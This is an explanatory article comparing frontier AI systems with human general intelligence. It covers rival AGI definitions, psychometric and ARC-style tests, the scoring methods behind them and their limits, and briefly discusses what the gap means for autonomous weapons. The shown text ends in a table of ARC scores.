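# How Far Current AI Is from the General Abilities of the Human Mind, and What That Means for Autonomous Weapons

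## What is being compared, and why there is no agreed measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. The gap between today's systems and people varies from one ability to another. Much of the disagreement about its size arises because people treat it as a single quantity and measure it in different ways.

That argument reached the front pages in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's report *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to judge whether Astra met the definition, though he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no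 longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu recounts in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI used Nvidia's chips to train Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That is a reason to treat his claim with care, though it doesn't make him wrong. His post also contained nothing to check, which is a larger problem. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but the September post did not mention that benchmark (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

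The AGI Society, a research association for the field, examined both claims a week after the release. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. The Society therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In one recent proposal, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage list ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra had results on several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had tested it directly on others.

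The Society also cautioned that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system yet has them all. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem in mathematics, but a different, unreleased model had produced it.

### What "general" means for a human mind

"General" partly means that one person can have many abilities, such as ball games, mathematics and selling cakes, to adapt an example from the writer Benjamin Todd's essay *Do we already have AGI?*. It also means that people can use what they learned in one job in another. A carpenter who takes over the accounts of a small firm already knows arithmetic, roughly what timber costs and has some idea of which customers pay late. A third part is the ability to learn new skills from little instruction and retain them. The carpenter can learn bookkeeping at forty from a few evenings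 of teaching and still know it next year.

Psychologists give "general intelligence" a narrower, statistical meaning. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, called *g*, accounts for much of the overlap. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the AI debate has largely left out this research, which matters for interpreting test scores. Because human abilities are correlated, a person's good exam result is some evidence about abilities the exam did not cover. Nobody can assume the same of a machine with a different history, so a model's result in law or mathematics may be little evidence of whether it can run a shop.

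The range of a system's abilities is also separate from their level. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes from this that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Few current definitions are so lenient. Most require both range and level, but they differ over whose level a system must match.

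### Four yardsticks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system with one well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. The division follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% signifies AGI, so a system that cannot store new memories loses 10 percentage points that excellence in mathematics cannot make up. On this scale GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The paper leaves out motor skill and touch, as well as the pooled expertise of all educated people, since no single adult has it. It makes no claim about economic value.

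Google DeepMind researchers used a more demanding comparison in their 2023 scheme, Levels of AGI. It compares systems with skilled adults, which in practice means people who have the skill in question. To reach the middle of the scale in translation, for example, a system has to translate about as well as the median translator. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels, "Emerging" is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, "Competent" is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A table in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls the 99th-percentile level "Exceptional". The scheme rates narrow and general ability separately, so the Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required, and what a system could do counts whether or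 not anyone has deployed it.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that on this scheme the systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI". The Competent level for general AI requires median skill across most tasks, but there is no agreed list of tasks to count. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the all-or-nothing split between narrow and general, and propose five degrees of breadth instead. DeepMind's successor framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. It proposes giving people the same tasks as the machines, and Google's post *Measuring progress toward AGI* specifies a demographically representative sample of adults. Such a sample sets a different standard from skilled adults, since a model could easily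 read a contract better than nine in ten people in the general population and still do worse than the median lawyer.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted in a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. This compares AI with humans at paid work and makes no exception for manual work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move even if the AI stayed the same. OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools.

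François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. He argues that a test score measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general capacity to reason. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks new to it. By that definition, a human-level system would learn an unfamiliar task with about as little practice as a person needs. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first.

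### One system, several verdicts

The language models of 2023 have received very different verdicts from people who did not dispute what the models could do. They were already AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard of breadth, but the best known of them was about a quarter of the way there by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, uses rival families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds if AGI is defined by task performance. It fails if AGI is defined by the psychological battery, DeepMind's levels or Chollet's efficiency of learning. On the economic definition it remains undecided, because there is not enough evidence that machines have replaced workers. He argues that the claim sounds strong because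 it uses the label "well-educated adult" without applying the ten-part test that gives the label its meaning. He did the scoring himself, in a preprint, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and nobody else has yet repeated it.

His pattern of passes and failures is also dated. Chollet's yardstick was then one of those on which AI looked weakest, but Astra has since scored very high on ARC-AGI-3, the newest puzzle set in that tradition. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. AI's standing on the economic yardstick has changed less. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, moved his old playlists from one music service to another, but that he had to babysit it for three hours. One anecdote about a superseded model proves little, but it illustrates the kind of information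 an employer would want and a puzzle score leaves out. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that there will never be a single test. That seems right, at least while the four yardsticks measure different quantities.

### How a frontier model works

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. It starts as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run vast amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Predicting well requires a grasp of grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers and actions that human graders approve or that pass automatic checks. Astra's training used more than 100,000 specialised chips.

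After that the numbers normally stay fixed. When someone uses the model, it builds a reply piece by piece from those numbers and from its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Todd, writing some months before Astra, estimated that the window holds roughly a week of experience. Anything that drops out of the window is lost to the model unless other software has saved a note of it. People, by contrast, have continual learning, meaning that new experience changes them lastingly.

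The software that keeps such notes is part of the harness, the program around a model that feeds it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Adding more around the model does not always help. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that some of the guidance OpenAI had carefully written for its models during the year now made Astra perform worse.

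People disagree about which of the two figures reflects Astra's real ability. Some hold that the raw intelligence is already sufficient and only the right harness is missing. Todd answers that some gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the harness yet, nobody has AGI yet either. Tools also complicate the measurement of human ability. A reader replied to Todd's essay that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and that software widens the difference. A score should therefore be reported with the model's name, the date and the harness, and a claim about human level should specify which tools the humans had.

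On all of the yardsticks, the scores show a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Todd's examples, from early 2026, were models that knew more languages than any human and could finish coding tasks of several hours, yet did worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days. Some of his examples, particularly computer use, will have dated, but the profile is still jagged. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Inc. Russia reports that the proof had passed independent technical checks by 27 November, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived but, as El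 Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) observes, he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to him that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, despite billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange, along with another user's good retort that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. How much earlier experience to count for each side is an open problem in measuring learning efficiency. But the retort does not answer LeCun's main point, which is that the same period has produced the proof but no car that can drive itself everywhere.

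### Three questions about the gap

How large the gap is, what it consists of and how long it will take to close are different questions, and a single percentage tends to blur them. On the scale developed by Hendrycks and colleagues, the total score rose from 27 percent for GPT-4 to 57 percent for GPT-5 in about two years, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Extending that trend would give a date for reaching 100 percent, but the date would mean little if the remaining points depended on an invention that nobody had made.

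Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, keeps the questions apart better than most. In October 2026 he brought his estimate for AGI forward to 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares this with his April list of what was still missing: learning continuously from experience, dependable memory, and reasoning free of elementary mistakes. The forecast is consistent with the list if he expects researchers to solve those problems soon. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human would pass that test, so it requires far more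 than the human level in his own definition.

### Where weapons come in

The term AGI has been linked to war since its earliest use. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in an article on military automation and the risks of technology. His definition, which METR quotes, required that systems be able to serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would normally need a human mind.

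An autonomous weapon needs far fewer abilities than a human mind has. It is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments define the term differently, but this definition is enough to classify simple cases. If a crew sends a drone towards a stretch of road and the drone picks out a vehicle there and strikes it, the drone is an autonomous weapon. If a pilot chooses the vehicle over a video link, it is not, however much of the flying the software does. The definition does not require general intelligence. The first drone has to navigate, recognise a shape and hit it, which it can do without being able to learn an unrelated task such as bookkeeping or remember what happened last week.

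Gubrud's standard covers any phase of an operation, and the drone performs only one. If machines already have the narrow abilities that make autonomous weapons destructive, forecasts of AGI are a poor guide to when the danger begins. The lack of other abilities could reduce the danger by limiting what the weapons can do, or increase it by making them worse at telling a soldier from a farmer.

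## Tests taken from human psychology

Psychologists have measured differences between human minds for more than a century, and the most detailed attempts to place AI on a human scale borrow their methods. The best-known result is the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model from August 2025. What the score means depends on where the tests came from, how one combines its ten component scores, and whether abilities correlate in machines as they do in people.

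### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor *g* in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Later researchers built on this idea to develop factor analysis. They give many tests to a large group of people, measure how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations. Suppose people who do well at number series also do well at picture puzzles, but have only slightly better vocabulary than average. The analysis would put number series and puzzles under one factor and vocabulary under another, with a weaker factor common to all three.

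The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory draws on many such studies, and above all on John Carroll's 1993 survey of them. It has three tiers. The top tier is *g*, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The second tier contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The third divides each broad ability into several narrow ones, such as induction or scanning a cluttered picture for a target. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed this structure since around 2000.

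Psychologists who accept the correlations still disagree about their cause. Some have taken *g* to be a real property of the brain, such as its speed. Others think tests correlate because each draws on an overlapping selection of many small processes, in which case *g* summarises mental performance but doesn't cause it. Either way, the factors describe how people differ from one another, and different factors could describe how machines differ.

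### Ten scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33, include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory. They divided the 10 points for each of their ten categories among narrower skills. For each skill they describe tasks and give examples, and a person then tries such tasks on the model and judges whether it can do them. One reasoning task is to say whether a shopper carrying a sealed can of crisps to the till knows that the crisps inside are mouldy. A memory task is to name a person the model "met" the day before. The tester checks for invented facts by asking about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

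| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
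| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30-point rise, 12 points came from the ability to process images and sound, which GPT-4 lacked as tested. Another 17 came from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. Both models scored zero for storage. For retrieval, both received 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for accuracy, because they often hallucinated, meaning that they stated falsehoods as facts. Both scored only 3 for speed, even though they can write a page in seconds.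 They received full credit for reading, writing and simple sums, but many of the other speed tasks involve images, sounds or a mouse pointer, which GPT-5 handled slowly.

The paper dates from October 2025. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scores still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% should not be read as a score for Astra or the current Claude models. Some advances since the paper could not raise the score anyway, because the scale stops at what a highly proficient educated adult can do. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not increase its score.

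Hendrycks and colleagues expected the objection that hand grading is imprecise. They reply that the descriptions are clear enough for readers to grade a system themselves and decide whether someone else's grades are reasonable. They also think a list of tasks will stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions, since testers can always use the best questions available. AI companies sometimes train on material close to a known test, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or substituting similar ones. These answers are sensible, but the total still depends partly on judgement. GPT-5 scored 58% in an earlier version of the profile.

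The paper acknowledges other limits. Its examples are all in English and not culturally neutral. It leaves out physical skills in order to measure the mind and not the quality of sensors and motors. A score of 100% stands for mastery of everything on the list, so many college graduates would presumably fall short of it. The score is the weighted share of the tasks that a grader thinks a model can do, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of people.

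### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one. Their main example is the context window. A programmer who wants a model to know a large codebase can load all of it into the window at the start of every session. The model then seems to remember the project, although it keeps nothing between sessions. This takes a lot of computation, and too much material can overload the mechanism the model uses to pick out what is relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the workaround fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

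Search is their other example. A model that looks up facts before answering will hallucinate less, which hides its unreliable access to its own knowledge. Search also hides the model's lack of a lasting record of private dealings, such as what a particular customer complained about last month. Developers can also connect the model to private files, but the authors regard retrieving documents as a poor substitute for a memory that experience updates.

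Relying on notes arguably shouldn't count against a machine, since people keep diaries too. Krakauer compares testing a modern model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also proposes testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, and scoring memory by how well the system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. Under that rule, a system that keeps a file of notes could earn marks for memory that Hendrycks and colleagues would be reluctant to give.

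The DeepMind researchers acknowledge a problem with their own position. If a system may go online during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure historical knowledge. For practical purposes, the length of the task a workaround can handle probably matters more than whether it is called memory. A workaround that lasts through a month of real work is close enough to memory for most employers, but anyone who extrapolates from one that works for only an afternoon could be badly misled.

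### One number from ten

The 57% is an ordinary average, so full marks in one ability can make up for nothing at all in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the parts of a mind depend on one another, and proposes a family of averages that allow less compensation. For ten scores $s_1$ to $s_{10}$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{s_1^{\,p}+s_2^{\,p}+\cdots+s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

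At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down further. GPT-5's scores, as percentages of each category, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. At $p=1$ the result is 57. At $p=0.5$ the square roots of the scores average about 7.0, and squaring that average gives 49. At $p=0.1$ the result is 20, and as $p$ approaches 0 it falls to 0.

The zero for memory storage causes the collapse. Because one of the ten scores adds nothing to the sum, the formula multiplies the average of the other nine by $(9/10)^{1/p}$, which is 0.81 at $p=0.5$, 0.35 at $p=0.1$ and about 0.00003 at $p=0.01$. The average of those nine falls only from 63 at $p=1$ to 58 as $p$ approaches 0. In that limit, the formula for all ten scores becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, which is zero if any score is zero.

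Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with one millionth, which he interprets as the smallest competence a test could detect. His table, which uses the earlier profile totaling 58%, therefore gives GPT-5 16% at $p=0$, although his text describes the value as near zero. The 16% mostly reflects the size of the substitute. On the current profile, one millionth of full marks gives 15%, a number a million times smaller gives 4%, and a true zero gives 0.

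Fourati's preferred summary averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which yields 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This figure is more robust, since GPT-5 would still get about 22% with true zeros and the current profile. He supports it by noting that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. Two matches are weak evidence, especially since each model was compared on a different benchmark, and there is no obvious reason why the share of puzzles a model solves should equal the share of a human mind it has.

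The choice of average matters for extrapolation because it changes how large the same advance appears. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from 0 to 54.

Strict averages also have drawbacks. Someone deaf from birth might score close to zero for hearing, and the geometric mean would put her general intelligence close to zero too, whatever else she could do. The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, a card-sorting task worth one point in the whole battery. When Fourati took geometric means inside that category, the 70% fell to 19% with the original weights and to 5% without them.

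Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among many, made to favour breadth, and warn that the total could mislead. For example, a system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and would in effect have amnesia. If the other nine scores were perfect and the zero counted as zero, Fourati's summary would give that system about 36%. Neither number would show that memory was what the system lacked, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. The 57% is useful for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 but nearly useless for measuring the distance left to cover.

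### Whether the human factors carry over

Using a human test battery on AI is easier to justify if machine abilities are organised somewhat like human ones. Krakauer tested part of that premise in April 2026 by treating language models as the test-takers and AI benchmarks as the parts of an intelligence test. His data cover 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores are missing, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting results on the old ones. Only 19 models had results on all five benchmarks in his main analysis, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and PhD-level science.

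A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among those 19 models, far more than *g* does in people. Part of the reason is that later models are better at almost everything. When he removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a share of about 66% and concluded that the scores showed achievement, akin to acquired knowledge, with little sign of fluid intelligence.

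So models do have a general factor, at least statistically, but Krakauer lists several reasons why it need not mean what *g* means in people. Developers design each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text from the internet, and aim at benchmarks they know about. None of this applies to a random sample of people. His five benchmarks also cover a narrow range of abilities, roughly those on which GPT-5 had nearly full marks, and none of them tests hearing or the storing of new memories. Outside that range the human pattern no longer holds. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics but could not remember the previous day, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person.

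The "fall" in the title refers to a weakening of the general factor. This factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the change to specialisation, as laboratories moved away from a shared approach of building ever larger models. He may be right, but each group contained only seven models. On a shorter set of four benchmarks, the figure fell further, to 64%, for models released from September 2024 onwards. That result comes from only four models with complete results, too few for his statistical check. A second factor did not pass the check in any of the groups that were large enough.

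He also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, which he reads as evidence that models trade one skill against another. That reading needs caution because when five tests contribute almost equally to a common factor, subtracting it forces each model's remaining scores to sum to nearly zero. The leftover correlations should therefore average about −0.25 even without any trade-off, and his average was −0.24. The clusters he finds are more interesting. Competition mathematics groups with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, but neither cluster is one of the ten categories in the AGI score.

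The Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities can still serve as a checklist of what people can do, which is mainly how Hendrycks and colleagues use them. But a machine's having one ability isn't reliable evidence that it has another, so each ability needs its own test.

### The OECD's scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, used expert judgement to compare AI with human abilities. It developed its AI Capability Indicators over five years and reports that 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 describes things AI has long done easily, and level 5 describes a system that can do everything the corresponding human ability involves. To reach a level, a system must do most of what the level describes, consistently and reliably.

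The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 in four abilities: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at level 2 in the other five: social interaction; problem solving; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. These ratings date from November 2024, when GPT-4o was among the leading models, so they predate GPT-5's profile. Language models only just reached level 3 for language, held back by weak analytical reasoning, hallucination and an inability to keep learning.

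For each scale, the experts looked for the best system of any kind, so the ratings do not describe any one machine. Creativity is at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while language models would typically be at level 2. The OECD also combines knowledge, learning and memory in one scale, which can hide a gap between them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for storing memories. On the OECD's combined scale, the leading systems reach the middle level even though, according to the scale's description, they lack real-time learning.

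The OECD acknowledges how much the results depend on the way it built the scales. Its experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so a cluster of 2s and 3s was to be expected. The scales also differ on when hallucination should disappear, with one implying level 3 and others level 5. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean 60% of human ability, and nothing suggests that the steps are equal. The indicators are broader than the AGI score, which leaves out handling objects and robotics. A later OECD paper compares AI's levels on the indicators with what different occupations require, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

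### DeepMind's taxonomy

DeepMind's researchers want to replace expert judgement with measurement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. Unlike the ten categories of the AGI score, it includes attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware, but the researchers would measure it across all the faculties.

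The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and an independent auditor. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. They also estimate the uncertainty, because a model's results can vary widely when it repeats a task.

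The scheme does not combine the ten scores into a total, so it needs no weights. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. In effect the verdict depends on the worst faculty, which is the extreme case of Fourati's argument. But the scheme avoids some of the arbitrariness of his formula, because each score is a percentile among real people and so has a meaning on its own.

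The independent auditor matters because Google builds some of the systems that the scheme would grade. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, even though this doesn't make the definition false. Private questions and outside checks would reduce that problem, as long as someone other than Google controls them.

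So far the scheme is mostly a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and the researchers do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to profile real ones. Google therefore launched *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* together with a public contest, with $200,000 in prizes, to design tests for the five faculties where good tests were scarcest: attention, metacognition, executive functions, social cognition and learning. It scheduled the results for 1 June 2026.

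## Tests of learning in unfamiliar situations

The best-known tests of learning are the ARC puzzles, which grew out of Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he explains that a developer can give a system skill by building in the relevant knowledge beforehand or by giving it vast amounts of practice. When neither is limited, a system can do very well at any number of tasks and still be unable to do a new one.

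### Chollet's definition

In full, Chollet's definition judges how efficiently a system learns by taking account of its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (the practice it had) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from that practice). Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and skill levels, the idea is roughly

$$\text{intelligence}\;\sim\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

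Suppose two people reach the same standard at bridge after fifty evenings of play. One had played whist, a similar game, all her life, and the other had never played cards. By this measure, the second is the better learner because he started with less experience.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job, and no general method exists for finding that program. He therefore designed his puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to keep the prior knowledge and experience involved small and equal for everyone. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals. They use no words or cultural symbols, and each comes with only a handful of examples.

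### A puzzle and a game

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the original format, in which the solver typically sees two to six pairs of small coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Suppose the first grid contains a red shape of four cells and a blue one of nine, and its partner contains only the blue shape. Both "keep the blue shape" and "keep the largest shape" fit. In the second pair, the largest shape is red and it remains, so the rule must concern size. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and produce the whole answer. The next puzzle has a different rule, perhaps that shapes fall as if under gravity, so remembering this one is little help. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle from the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, whose rules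 have more steps.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small computer games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a format in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nothing changes until the player acts. One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer has to press keys to find out what moves, what blocks it and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who gets through the first level without understanding it will soon get stuck.

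ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played the game tu93 in a setup that let it write and run code. Astra began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. Without those tools, it kept notes in its own shorthand. One line, from another game, recorded the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

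### Counting moves

Finishing a game isn't enough for a high score. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the level earns

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above full credit. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1 to 5 out of a total of 15. A player who matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as long on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score $(1+2+3+4\times0.25)/15$, or about 47%.

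The human figure comes from paid members of the public in San Francisco, ten for each game, who had never seen the game. For each level, the designers rank only the people who finished it by number of actions and take the person in the middle, or just above the middle when the number of people is even. The designers kept a game if at least two of the ten finished it, though six or more finished many of the games. ARC Prize's statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's own records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low estimate, but the rules would lead one to expect an average well below 100%. An AI that scores close to 100% is doing better than the typical tester.

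The score also counts only a model's moves, so the model can reason between them for as long as its operators will pay for. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 before bonuses. Chollet's team chose to count moves because a move is the unit of experience in a game. The score therefore measures how well a model learns from little experience, but it is a poor measure of how cheaply the model learns.

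### Eighteen months of scores

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Language models without a reasoning stage | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Leading reasoning models | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
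| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

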